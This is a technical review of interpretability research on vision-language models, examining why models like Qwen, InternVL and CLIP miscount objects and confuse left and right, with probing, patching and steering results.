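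Taking the largest running count also can't be the whole rule. In a picture with three circles and five triangles, it would give "five" whether the question was about circles or triangles. The model must have some way to pick the count for the right kind of object, and the experiments don't show what it is.

A direct test could use two pictures with the same layout, one with three circles and five triangles and the other with five circles and three triangles. Both contain eight shapes, so copying vectors that carry only the total from one to the other should have no effect. If copying the vectors at a few late image tokens changes the model's answer for the number of circles from three to five, those tokens carry a count for a particular kind of shape.

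### Stones that a probe finds and the model miscounts

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, used pictures of Go boards in which the model has to count the black stones and ignore the white ones. They first trained a small model from scratch to count up to 99 characters in text, but only up to 49 stones in pictures. The model counted up to 49 stones perfectly and was always wrong from 50 on, although it could count 75 characters in text.

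To find the cause, the researchers trained a linear probe on the image encoder's output to detect whether each patch held a black stone, using only boards with at most 49. They then added up the detections:

$$N_H=\sum_{i=1}^{L} f_{\text{probe}}(z_i),$$

where $z_i$ is the vector for patch $i$. The sum was right for boards with up to 120 black stones. When the researchers masked between one and five of the detected stones on boards within the training range, the model's answer dropped by exactly that number, so the model does use these vectors.

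In another task, the small model had to judge whether a picture contained as many stones as a text contained characters. For 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model separates the stones and has some representation of their quantity, but can't convert it into a number word. In 74% of cases, the attention heads needed for counting in pictures didn't overlap with those needed for counting in text.

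The researchers then tested Qwen3-VL-32B on six-by-six boards with up to 20 black stones. Other open models failed to count even fewer than ten. Qwen's counting accuracy fell above about five black stones and approached zero by 15. Yet a probe could detect the stones with more than 99% accuracy through the first 40 layers of the language model, and the sum of its detections was off by less than 0.1 stones on average.

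This is good evidence that Qwen can select and separate the black stones, at least on a board where each stone fits exactly in one image token. But it doesn't show that Qwen tallies them, because the probe only classifies one position at a time and the researchers add up the results. A model with perfect information about every stone but no tally would give the same probe results. The comparison task gives some evidence of a tally, but only in the small model, and a rough impression of quantity might be enough to score 70%.

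Qwen's wrong answers also spread widely around the true number, which fits a noisy tally at least as well as an exact tally that the model fails to turn into the right number word. The small model's errors clustered at 49, the largest number of stones it had seen in training, and at a few small numbers. It had never learned to connect more than 49 stones with a number word, so its failure may have little to do with Qwen's errors on 15.

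### The true count and the spoken count

El-Shangiti and colleagues looked for the count at the last token of the prompt, where the model starts to generate its answer. If a probe can read the count there, the information has already passed from the image tokens to that position. For each of the four models, the researchers trained one set of probes to predict the true number of objects and another to predict the number the model would output.

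A probe that had to place all the counts along a single line did poorly. The other three types of probe predicted the true count with F1 scores above 80%, where F1 combines how many cases a probe finds with how often it is right. InternVL2-1B answered only 24–30% of these questions correctly. Probes could read the true count in earlier layers than the count the model gave as its answer, which was clearest near the final layer.

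The researchers then asked whether the two kinds of probe read the same directions in the model's vectors. They took the main directions of each probe's weights, $U_{\text{true}}$ and $U_{\text{spoken}}$, and averaged the singular values of their product:

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\big(U_{\text{true}}^{\top}U_{\text{spoken}}\big).$$

When the true count and the output count each have one direction, their alignment is the absolute value of the cosine between those directions. If the true count lies along $(1, 0)$ and the output count along $(0.6, 0.8)$, the alignment is 0.6. The measured alignment was close to zero for the nonlinear probes and limited even for the linear ones. El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the models encode the right count but read their answer from different directions.

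The low alignment is weaker evidence than it seems. Qwen3-VL-8B was right more than 90% of the time on two of the four sets, so the true counts and the model's answers are nearly the same labels there. Even two networks trained on identical labels can end up with very different weights if they start from different random values. A useful control would be to measure the alignment between two probes that both predict the true count. If that were also near zero, the measure would reveal little about how the model reads out its answer.

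Steering provides a causal test. If the model is about to say $\hat y$ and the true count is $y$, the researchers add the difference between the probe's weights for the two numbers:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\text{RMS}(h)\,\frac{w_y-w_{\hat y}}{\|w_y-w_{\hat y}\|}.$$

The factor $\text{RMS}(h)$ scales the change to the typical size of the numbers in $h$. In InternVL2-1B, the only model tested, accuracy on objects of several colours and shapes rose from about 27% to 46%. On two other sets it rose by 6–8 points. Changes in random directions didn't help, and strong ones reduced accuracy.

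The probe's directions therefore influence the model's answer. But the method needs the true answer to choose the direction, so it can't correct a model whose errors are unknown. It also doesn't show that the model represented the right count before the change. A better test would steer the model towards a randomly chosen wrong number. If that worked equally well, the direction would control the answer whether or not the model had counted correctly.

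A more practical method uses a probe to detect when the model is likely to be wrong, then tells the model so and asks again. This improved accuracy by 5.3 points on average. InternVL2-4B gained the most, rising from 34.6% to 50.2%, although asking again about every picture raised it slightly more, to 50.9%. For InternVL2-1B on the same set, asking again about every picture lowered accuracy from 26.5% to 23.5%, while using the probe raised it to 31.8%.

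### Redirecting attention

If models miscount because they don't attend to the objects enough, more attention should help. Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, tested 18 ways of changing the attention weights in Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi-VL-A3B. Some changed the attention to all the image tokens. Others outlined the objects with a segmentation model and doubled the attention to patches containing an object. The table shows accuracy on synthetic pictures with textured backgrounds and on photographs from FSC-147, a counting dataset.

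| Change in attention | Qwen, synthetic | Qwen, photographs | Kimi, synthetic | Kimi, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 22% | 32% | 16% |
| All image tokens doubled, all layers | 7% | 23% | 16% | 20% |
| Objects doubled, early layers | 35% | 22% | 29% | 18% |
| Objects doubled, middle layers | 11% | 22% | 24% | 16% |
| Objects doubled, late layers | 33% | 20% | 30% | 14% |
| Objects doubled and background halved, late layers | 35% | 26% | 30% | 14% |

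Sengupta and colleagues recommend using the objects' outlines in early or late layers, but the evidence for any benefit is weak. On the synthetic pictures, none of the 18 changes improved Kimi's accuracy, and Qwen's best result was 37%. The scores on photographs seem to be based on about 50 images, so Qwen's rise from 22% to 26% would be a difference of two photographs.

Doubling the attention to objects in Qwen3-VL-8B's middle layers lowered accuracy on synthetic pictures from 33% to 11%. Che and colleagues found that information about the count moves out of the image tokens in the middle layers of a related model, so extra attention there may disturb a step that depends on precise attention weights. Also halving the attention to the background changed accuracy on these pictures by at most one or two points. The effect would probably be larger if Qwen3-VL-8B relied heavily on counts stored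 in the background, although half of the attention may be enough to read them.

### Which step fails?

The studies gave the models different things to count, and this explains some of their disagreement.

| Study | Contents of the pictures | What the model counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Up to three kinds of shape, scattered | Each kind separately | 1–20 of each |
| Che and colleagues (patching) | Black dots | All of them | 1–10 |
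| Hasani and colleagues | Mostly identical shapes, some kinds in blocks | Mostly all of them | 1–9 in most tests |
| Pang and colleagues (Qwen3-VL) | Black and white stones | The black ones | 0–20 |
| El-Shangiti and colleagues | One or several colours and shapes | All of them | 1–9 |
| Sengupta and colleagues | Shapes on plain or textured backgrounds | All of them | Up to 50 |

The models' errors on simple pictures probably don't come from failing to separate the objects. The Go board results are evidence against that explanation, although the boards' layout makes separation unusually easy. Separation may be a problem in crowded photographs. The cues in DecoyCount hardly helped with dense fields of objects, which could mean that the models can't tell the objects apart or that they can't keep a tally of so many.

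The explanation that models encode the right count but output the wrong number is best supported for small groups, where El-Shangiti and colleagues could read the true count just before the answer. However, the objects in their pictures have a fixed size, so the total coloured area grows almost in step with the number of objects, and a probe could estimate the count from that area. Che and colleagues warn that, with such simple pictures, a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy before the language model has processed anything. Pang and colleagues avoid this problem by adding white stones in varying numbers, but their probe doesn't measure a tally.

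For larger groups, an unreliable tally explains more of the evidence. Hasani and colleagues found that the model's running counts were less distinct for pictures than for text, and that the model became less sensitive to them beyond five objects. In Che and colleagues' study, the model's vectors for one to four dots formed separate clusters, while those for larger numbers increasingly overlapped. Larger counts also became readable only in deeper layers, which suggests that the model may run out of layers.

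When Hasani and colleagues drew lines dividing each picture into four regions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on 10 to 20 objects rose from 10.0% to 50.4%. Asking it to reason step by step on the undivided pictures raised accuracy to only 15.3%. The correct answer is the same with or without the lines, so an inability to say numbers between 10 and 20 can't be the main cause of these errors. The lines might help the model separate the objects, but they also let it tally a few objects at a time, and CountScope showed clearer counts in the divided pictures.

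When the objects in a mixed group are simple, selecting the right kind seems to be the smaller problem. A probe can pick out the black stones almost perfectly, and most of Qwen2.5's wrong answers on VLMCountBench are close to the correct count. Wu and Latecki's results for rendered scenes also suggest this, since Qwen2.5-VL usually counted two groups well enough when asked about each separately. Selection is a larger problem in photographs with decoys, where it is often unclear what belongs to the group.

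Separate running counts might also explain why Qwen3-VL-8B had trouble with mixed shapes when it only had to give the total. If the model keeps one count for circles and another for triangles, it has to add them to get the total. A rule that takes the largest count instead would give "four" for four circles and three triangles. Checking whether the model's wrong totals match the size of the largest group would test this without access to its internals.

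## Why does CLIP confuse left and right?

CLIP recognises a dog and a sofa, but it can hardly distinguish a dog to the left of the sofa from one to the right. Researchers have proposed three explanations: web captions rarely state the relation, CLIP's training objective doesn't reward learning it, and compressing a picture or a sentence into one vector loses the relation.

*ReCLIP* (Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) showed the problem early, using computer-drawn scenes. Six versions of CLIP had to choose between a caption such as "A blue sphere to the left of a red cylinder" and the same caption with the opposite relation. They were right 43–53% of the time, about the same as guessing (50%). When the wrong caption instead named an object missing from the scene, they were right 90–96% of the time.

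### Photographs that differ only in arrangement

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, moved the test to real photographs. Their What'sUp benchmark has 820 pictures in sets of four, such as a mug on, under, left of and right of a table. In ordinary photographs, a model could often guess the arrangement because mugs are usually on tables, but in What'sUp every arrangement is equally common. The researchers also built two larger tests, COCO-spatial and GQA-spatial, from existing photo collections. All 18 models they tested did far worse than people.

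| Model | What'sUp | COCO-spatial | GQA-spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.0% | 47.4% | 46.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 26.1% | 49.5% | 47.3% |
| BLIP, tuned to answer questions | 47.8% | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| XVLM, tuned on COCO | 42.1% | 71.0% | 68.1% |
| People | 100.0% | 97.3% | 99.0% |

XVLM had the best average, probably because its training data included boxes showing where objects are. CLIP ViT-B/32 chose the correct caption for both photographs in an opposing pair at most 1% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. This suggests that it often scores the same caption highest for both photographs.

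### Left for whom?

Kamath and colleagues then searched LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP. Common spatial expressions appeared in 0.22% of captions, and "to the left of" in 0.0005%, or roughly 10,000 captions. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) checked samples by hand and estimated that only 0.1% of the captions describe a spatial relation that the picture shows. They argue that people leave out position because "a cat and a dog" is usually enough, and "a cat left of a dog" would suggest that the cat's position matters.

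The captions that do mention left and right are ambiguous. If a woman faces the camera with a dog at her left side, the dog appears on the right of the picture. Suppose 70% of caption writers take the viewer's perspective and 30% take the woman's. "Left" then means the left of the picture in 70% of such captions and the right in 30%, so much of the signal cancels out, and with an even split all of it would.

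One experiment suggests that a word's frequency in the training captions matters. "Background" appears in 0.84% of LAION's captions, far more often than "behind". On a test where guessing would score 50%, two CLIP models trained on LAION scored 52% when the captions said that one object was behind another, and 67% when they said it was in the background.

In their 2026 paper, Kamath and colleagues compared 32 open CLIP models and found that neither larger models nor more training data of the same kind improved What'sUp scores. In the 2023 study, fine-tuning CLIP on four million captions with spatial expressions raised its What'sUp score only from 31.0% to 33.1%. Adding captions with the opposite preposition as hard negatives lowered it to 29.3%. However, the training loss in that run stayed around 5.0, while a model that gave a caption and its opposite equal probability would have a loss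 near 0.69, so the run may have failed for reasons unrelated to prepositions.

### A small model that learns the relation

Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, tested whether CLIP's objective can teach left and right when the data is ideal. In one version, the experiment works as follows:

1. Each picture is a row of ten pixels. One or two of them contain an object, numbered from 1 to 20, and the rest are empty.
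2. A caption says that an object is in the image, or that one object is on the left of another.
3. Two small transformers turn the picture and the caption into one vector each, and train with CLIP's contrastive loss.
4. Objects 1 to 15 appear alone and in pairs during training. Objects 16 to 20 appear only alone.
5. The test pictures show pairs of objects from 16 to 20. The model has to pick the right caption from all those in the training and test sets.

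A model with a single layer in each encoder picked the right caption 82% of the time with 20 objects and 89% with 25. A model that recognised both objects but ignored their order would score about 50%. Training on more kinds of object improved results for new pairs, but training on more arrangements of the same objects made little difference.

Contrastive training can therefore produce a rule for left and right that works for new pairs, even when the model encodes each input as a single vector and compares vectors by cosine similarity. This is further evidence against the geometric proof in *Is CLIP ideal?* that such an embedding space can't represent spatial relations.

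### How attention tilts to one side

The vector for each pixel starts as the sum of a token embedding $E$, which encodes the object, and a positional embedding $P$, which encodes the place. Leaving biases aside, the class token's attention score for a pixel has four parts:

$$(E+P)W(E+P)^{\top}=EWE^{\top}+EWP^{\top}+PWE^{\top}+PWP^{\top},$$

where $W$ combines the query and key matrices. In the second part, the class token's own embedding meets the positions of the pixels. Yamamoto and colleagues found that, in models that handle new pairs, this part rises or falls steadily along the row. It tilts attention towards one side.

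For the tilt to encode order, it has to outweigh the head's preference for particular objects. Let $T$ be the difference in score due to the objects and $\Pi$ the difference due to their places. Swapping the objects reverses the sign of $T$ but not of $\Pi$, so a head favours the same side in both pictures only if

$$|\Pi|>|T|.$$

Suppose object 19 scores 1 point more than object 17 wherever it is. The table shows which object gets more attention when the tilt to the right is strong and when it is weak.

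| Picture | Tilt of 2 | Tilt of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 on the left, 19 on the right | 19, by 3 | 19, by 1.5 |
| 19 on the left, 17 on the right | 17, by 1 | 19, by 0.5 |

With the strong tilt, the head always copies mostly from the object on the right, whatever it is. Other heads tilt to the left, so the class token receives the two objects through different heads and gets a different vector for each arrangement. With the weak tilt, the head always copies mostly from object 19, whichever side it is on.

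To test whether the model depends on the tilt, the researchers removed parts of the attention score in the trained image encoder.

| Part removed | 20 objects | 25 objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 89% |
| Class token's embedding × pixel's position | 55% | 61% |
| Class token's position × pixel's position | 81% | 88% |
| Query bias × pixel's position | 81% | 88% |
| All three | 50% | 50% |

With all three parts removed, the model could still identify which two objects were present. The tilt also appeared in four-by-four pictures and in scenes with three objects. But a version with rotary position encoding, which marks positions by rotating the queries and keys, learned the task without positional embeddings. The ablation therefore shows what this model relies on, but other models may solve the task differently.

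The basic task is also easier than it sounds, because every two-object caption says "left" and the text encoder only has to represent which object comes first. When the captions used both "left" and "right", a one-layer text encoder failed on new pairs. With a second layer, the model ranked both correct captions above all the others 92% of the time.

### From the preposition to the sentence vector

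In CLIP itself, some of the relation disappears on the text side. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, generated captions from descriptions of photographs and changed one thing in each, for example turning "on" into "beneath". They trained a linear probe to read the relation from the original captions, then tested it on the changed ones. Their stability metric, EICS, is the probe's accuracy on the new label minus chance:

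$$\text{EICS}=\Pr\big[f(h(\tilde x))=\tilde y\big]-\frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}.$$

Here $h(\tilde x)$ is the vector for the changed caption, $f$ is the probe, $\tilde y$ is the new label and $|\mathcal C|$ is the number of possible labels. With 16 relations, chance is 0.0625, so a probe that predicts the new relation 13% of the time scores about 0.07, and a perfect probe scores 0.938. The table gives the results for the top layer of CLIP ViT-B/32's text encoder.

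| What the probe reads | Colour | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-text vector | 0.312 | 0.070 |
| Average of all the caption's tokens | 0.309 | 0.093 |
| Tokens of the changed word itself | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| Simple word counts | 0.332 | 0.372 |

The end-of-text vector retains almost as much about colour as a list of the caption's words does, but less than a fifth as much about the relation. The high scores at the changed word show only that its vector still identifies the word, not that CLIP encodes which object is on which.

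These figures overstate how much CLIP loses from a short caption, because most of the captions contain five sentences, each with its own relation. When the caption contains only the changed sentence, the spatial score rises to 0.487, about half the score from word counts. The metric also penalises confusion between near-synonyms. When Garg and Shani merged groups such as "above" and "over" in the longer captions, CLIP's score rose from 0.066 to 0.227, while word counts scored 0.375. Only 91 of the 1,491 spatial changes exchange "left of" and "right of", so these results are weak evidence about that pair.

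### What the image vector retains

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, studied the image side in ten encoders, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP 2. They took the vector $z(I)$ of each picture, subtracted the vector of its mirror image $FI$, and halved the result:

$$z^-=\tfrac12\big(z(I)-z(FI)\big).$$

Whether a caption scores higher with a picture or with its mirror image depends only on the part of the image vector that changes when the picture is mirrored. On What'sUp photographs, a probe could use this part to tell left from right 77–99% of the time, but matching the photographs to captions with the encoders' own text vectors did no better than chance. A search through a million captions found no pair that reliably separated left from right for nine of the ten encoders. As with colours and shapes, the image vector contains information that the text vectors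 don't align with.

In other pictures, the summary vector seems to lose the information. The researchers pasted two objects onto a plain background and rotated their arrangement in steps of 90 degrees. The summary vector distinguished almost perfectly between objects side by side and objects one above the other. But probes identified the object on the left with only 46–59% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Probes also performed at chance on cluttered photographs.

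The results may differ because the What'sUp images give a probe an extra cue. The mug moves from one side of the table to the other, so a probe can succeed by detecting which side is empty. In the pasted pictures, both places are always occupied, so the vector has to represent which object is in which place (a binding problem).

The patch vectors still contain the answer. For the query "a dog to the left of a sofa", Mostajabdaveh and Zhou calculate, up to a scaling factor,

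$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_j\,\big(p_j\cdot t_{\text{sofa}}-p_j\cdot t_{\text{dog}}\big),$$

where $p_j$ is the vector for patch $j$, the $t$ vectors represent the two names, and $x_j$ runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The result is positive if the patches that resemble a sofa are further right than those that resemble a dog. They added this score to the usual similarity and searched 118,287 photographs. Accuracy at ranking the right arrangement above the reverse rose from 51–53% to 81–96%, without any training. The method has to know which objects and relation the query names. When a parser had to extract them from ordinary sentences, average accuracy was only 63%.

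### Data, objective or pooling?

CLIP received little guidance about left and right because captions describing them were scarce and ambiguous, but better captions alone may not be enough. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on about 374,000 photographs, varying the share of captions that stated a true relation from 0% to 100%. Average accuracy on left and right was 50.0%, and a larger share didn't help. Making half of the stated relations false made no difference either, so ambiguity doesn't explain these models' poor accuracy.

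The objective matters because it determines whether a model needs to learn the relation. In the small model's training data, ten of about 2,200 pictures show any given pair in the reverse order. With random batches of 50, a picture's batch includes its swapped caption about one time in five. This almost never happens in CLIP's training. The small model shows that the contrastive objective can teach left and right when captions are consistent and such swaps are common.

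It can't prove that web-trained CLIP would learn the relation under the same conditions, because its objects are single pixels that always look the same and the phrase "is on the left of" is a single token. Yamamoto and colleagues also leave open whether large models trained on natural images develop the same tilt. When Mostajabdaveh and Zhou added the exact left–right opposite of each example to the batches, their models still scored only 47–53% on photographs. But these models processed 29 million examples, while CLIP processed over 400 times as many, so they may have had too little training.

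The loss of spatial information in pooling is better seen as a result of training than as a separate cause. The small model also compresses each picture into one class token, yet it preserves the order of the objects. If training rarely rewards telling left from right, it does little to make the encoders keep the relation in their summary vectors, or to align the image and text vectors where some of it survives. Pooling alone can't explain the failures on What'sUp, where a probe can still recover the answer from the image vector.

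Researchers could test this account on the small model with little compute. They could keep the same pictures and captions but put a caption and its swapped version in the same batch less and less often. If the tilt in attention disappears as these pairs become nearly as rare as in CLIP's training, a lack of reward is enough to cause the failure, even with perfect captions.

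## Where do LLaVA-style models get left and right from?

LLaVA-style models get left and right mainly from the image encoder, which adds each patch's position to its image token. To answer "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", the language model copies this position information to the question's tokens and works out the answer there. The language model could also use its own position information, because it numbers the image tokens and receives them row by row. Researchers separate these two sources by changing one and leaving the other intact.

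### Position first, then colour

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* uses pictures of three coloured squares in a row and incomplete sentences such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". The researchers copied the vector at the prompt's last token from one run of Qwen2-VL-7B into another, one layer at a time. The runs differed in the squares' colours and the direction asked about, which allows three outcomes. Suppose the run receiving the vector has a picture of red, green and blue squares, and its correct answer is "red". The vector comes from a run where the correct answer is the colour of the third square, black.

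| Layer of the copied vector | Answer | What the vector carries |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | "red" | Nothing that changes the answer |
| 20–22 | "blue" | The place of the square ("third") |
| 23–27 | "black" | The colour itself |

The model therefore identifies the relevant position before it retrieves the colour. This is consistent with the position ID heads that Assouel and colleagues found in the same model. The three outcomes appeared in the same order in four other models, including Gemma 3 4B and Pixtral-12B.

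### Order in the background

To find where the places come from, the researchers trained linear probes on image tokens as they left the projector, before the language model processed them. The probes were trained on 90 pictures to label the squares' tokens as first, second or third, and were almost always right on new pictures. They also gave each square's label to the empty background above and below it, so the labels formed vertical strips.

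The squares were always in the same three places, so a probe could succeed by using a token's column. Another test shifted the whole row so that one spot held the third square in one layout and the first in the other. A probe trained on both layouts could still tell which of the two squares was in that spot, so the encoder represents order as well as absolute position.

When the strips appear depends on how the encoder marks position. Gemma's encoder adds a learned position vector to every patch at the start, and a probe already has perfect accuracy at that point. Qwen2-VL's encoder uses rotary position encoding. A probe on it starts at chance, and the strips form over the first five to ten layers.

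Swapping encoded strips between two pictures shows that the language model uses the encoder's position information. The second picture had the same squares as the first, in reverse order. The researchers replaced the first picture's left strip, which contained the red square, with the second picture's right strip, which also contained a red square. They then replaced the first picture's right strip, which contained the blue square, with the second picture's left strip, which also contained a blue square. The language model still received red before blue, but the encoder had now marked red as being on the right. The answer changed from "red" to "blue", whether the researchers swapped the strips at the language model's input or in any layer up to about 24.

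Swapping only the squares' own tokens did not reliably change the answer. Assouel and colleagues did redirect retrieval in this model by changing only the keys of an object's own tokens, but they changed them in the layers that retrieve colours and shapes, so the background may have had little chance to restore the object's original place.

### The language model's backup

The researchers then removed the encoder's information about order by replacing each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour alone in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those of an empty picture. Accuracy fell from 100% to 60% in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 98% to 57% in Gemma, compared with 33% for guessing.

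The remaining accuracy seems to come from the language model. With the encoder's signal gone, swapping only the squares' own tokens in layers 11–20 of Qwen2-VL-7B did change the answer. The language model can evidently rebuild the squares' order, presumably from the sequence in which the tokens arrive. The rebuilt positions are almost purely relative, such as "first of three".

Pixtral is an exception. Exchanging strips had no effect at its language model's input and worked only in layers 8–17, the layers where the backup appears. Its language model may have to construct the order by itself, which could explain why Pixtral correctly completed only 55% of the sentences about squares.

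### Correcting failures on photographs

If the encoder's signal is too weak in some photographs, strengthening it should correct errors. The researchers added the probes' directions to every image token,

$$h_t'=h_t+\alpha d,$$

where $d$ stands for the directions and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They tested this on COCO photographs with questions about left and right or above and below. An answer counted only if the model gave it with both orders of the options, so guessing would score 25%.

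| | Qwen2-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 60% | 53% |
| Failures corrected, best strength for each item | 54.5% | 40.2% |
| Failures corrected, one strength for all items | 42.6% | 26.8% |
| Failures corrected by random directions, best strength for each item | 13.1% | 9.6% |

The highest figure, about 55%, is an upper bound, because choosing the best strength for each item requires knowing the right answer. When the researchers chose the strength on one set of failures and tested it on another, the change corrected 22–38% of the second set. For left and right in Gemma, it corrected 9 of 41 failures, while random directions corrected 7. The figures also leave out correct answers that the change may have made wrong.

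It is also unclear whether the method strengthens the contrast between left and right, because the formula as written adds the same vector to every token, which leaves the difference between a token on the left and one on the right unchanged. In Qwen2-VL-2B, directions from a left–right probe corrected 33% of the failures on above and below, almost as many as directions from a probe trained for above and below (35%). The researchers take this as evidence of a shared code for order, but a less specific effect of the added vector could also explain it. The exchange of strips is stronger evidence for the encoder's role.

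### Mirroring only the position code

An experiment from November 2026 changes the encoder's position information without touching anything else. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, left every pixel in place and reversed the column numbers that the encoder gives to the patches:

$$w'=W-1-w.$$

In a grid with $W=24$ columns, a patch in column 3 gets the position code of column 20. If the encoder's position code determines left and right, the model should answer as it does when the picture itself is flipped. The researchers also reversed the position numbers that the language model uses for the same tokens. They used 383 two-option left–right questions about photographs from the benchmark CV-Bench.

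| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer matches the answer for the flipped picture | 8.6% | 6.3% | 19.8% |
| The same, after mirroring the encoder's code | 93.2% | 89.6% | 84.3% |
| Answers changed by mirroring the encoder's code | 95.4% | 93.9% | 88.5% |
| Answers changed by mirroring the language model's numbers | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

The last two rows cover questions the model answered correctly for both the original and flipped pictures. On similar questions about above and below, mirroring the columns changed only 3–8% of the answers, so the effect is specific to the horizontal axis.

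With only two options, though, any disturbance that changes an answer produces the "flipped" one, so Cui and colleagues also tried other rearrangements of the columns. In these three models, random rearrangements that reversed the order of the two objects changed answers 26–31 percentage points more often than random rearrangements that kept it. Those that kept the order still changed 17–44% of answers, so part of the effect is disruption. Shifting every column by half the picture's width changed about 80%. This shift swaps the two halves of the picture, so it often reverses the objects too, but in InternVL3-2B it changed answers even more often when it kept their order than when it reversed it.

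What'sUp is a stricter test because it offers four options. After the mirroring, 72% of answers switched to the opposite side in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 91% in Qwen3-VL-4B and 95% in InternVL3-2B, and most of the rest became "on" or "under". Random rearrangements seldom switched answers to the opposite side in the Qwen models, but the shift by half the width did so about as consistently as the mirroring. The models therefore seem to need a position code that is coherent across the picture.

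How the models read printed words is another sign that the edit acts like a flip. With the mirrored code, the Qwen2.5-VL models could no longer read single words, but about a third of their attempts began with the word's last letters in reverse order. The edit also lowered counting accuracy by 16–18 points, although flipping the picture did not affect it.

Mirroring the language model's position numbers has little effect, but this is weak evidence in the case of Qwen2.5-VL because its horizontal numbers hardly change the attention computation. The same edit changes InternVL3's computation far more and still leaves almost all answers intact. Reordering the image tokens without changing their position numbers also had little effect in all three model families.

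When Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's horizontal code, accuracy fell to chance, about 50%. On the few questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B still answered consistently, reversing the order and the numbers in the language model changed about 30% of the answers. This is consistent with the order and numbers being a weak backup that matters mainly when the encoder's signal is missing.

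In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirroring the code affects answers almost entirely through four of the encoder's 32 layers, the only ones where every patch can attend to the whole picture. The other 28 limit attention to small windows. Mirroring the code in just those four layers changed as many answers as mirroring it in all 32, and mirroring it in only the last layer changed 72.5% of answers. Mirroring it in the 28 windowed layers changed 6.7%.

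### Spatial IDs on the words for objects

The position information in the image tokens still has to reach the answer. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* traces part of that route by running a model on a photograph and on its mirror image with the same question. The researchers swapped the vectors of some tokens between the two runs at one layer and measured how far the answer moved towards the mirror image's answer. Swapping the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers, but the effect then faded. Swapping all the text tokens shifted the answer in later layers. Swapping only the words for the two objects, such as "dog" and "cat", shifted it in a narrow band of layers in between.

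The researchers call what these words carry a spatial ID, and extracted it as follows:

1. They placed an object in each cell of a four-by-four grid, on varied backgrounds, and asked whether it was there.
2. They recorded the vector $\phi_L(o;i,j)$ at the object's word in layer $L$, for object $o$ in cell $(i,j)$.
3. They subtracted the object's average over all 16 cells, $\bar\phi_L(o)$, which removes what the object is and leaves where it is.
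4. They averaged the result over $N$ objects:

$$\Delta_L(i,j)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\phi_L(o_n;i,j)-\bar\phi_L(o_n)\big].$$

The 16 IDs form a rough grid when plotted along their main horizontal and vertical directions. The vectors for the words "left" and "right" each lie closer to the IDs from the matching side of the picture.

To test whether models use the IDs, the researchers added the ID for one place to the vector for an object's word and subtracted the ID for the opposite place. On COCO photographs, this reversed which of the two answers was more probable in a median of 64.4% of cases across 11 models, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The difference is good evidence that the IDs influence answers, but the high rate for random vectors suggests that the changes were large enough to disturb the model in other ways. The paper describes its basic steering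 experiment as adding an ID five times as long as the vector it changes.

### Through the words of the question

In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) compared this route with a direct one, in which the last token gets information straight from the image tokens. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on one picture and, in every layer, replaced the question words' vectors with those from a run on a second picture that had a different answer. For photographs and spatial questions, the second picture was a mirror image. The image tokens then supported one answer and the question words' vectors supported another. The table shows how often the model gave the answer supported by the question words' vectors.

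| Question | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | 0% | 3% |
| Where is one object relative to another? | 98% | 91% |
| Where in the picture is the object? | 0% | 90% |

For relations, the model thus relies on information that has already moved from the picture to the words. The last row shows that the route can also depend on the kind of picture. Salazar and colleagues suggest that a crowded photograph may require the model to find the object first, whereas a drawing with a single shape doesn't. Their key results also held for InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5.

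The experiments also show why blocking attention can mislead. Qwen3-VL-4B normally names objects by the direct route. But when the picture was random noise and the question's words carried vectors from a run on a real photograph, it still named the object correctly 82% of the time. The model can therefore fall back on the words. In Neo and colleagues' knockout experiment, the answers LLaVA still got right may have come from the words only because the usual route was blocked.

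For relations in photographs, the last token could not make up for the question's words losing access to the image. Accuracy fell by 34.9 points when those words could not attend to the image, but by only 1.5 points when the last token couldn't.

### How exactly must the model locate the objects?

*Grounding Isn't Knowing* tests whether a model has to locate two objects precisely to identify the spatial relation between them. The researchers replaced the image tokens showing one object with an average token. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the score for drawing a box around that object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but accuracy on What'sUp relations fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. When they also replaced the adjacent tokens, the box score dropped to 2.6% and relation accuracy to 89.7%. The paper concludes that the model needs the objects' approximate locations, but not their exact outlines.

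That conclusion is plausible, since "left of" depends on little more than the objects' centres. But the experiment can't show how rough the model's idea of their positions can be, because the other object remained visible, and in a picture with only two objects its position often reveals the answer. A patch of average tokens could also mark where something is missing. The test is uninformative for LLaVA-1.5-7B, because the model got only 24.8% of the relations right to begin with, and guessing gives 25%.

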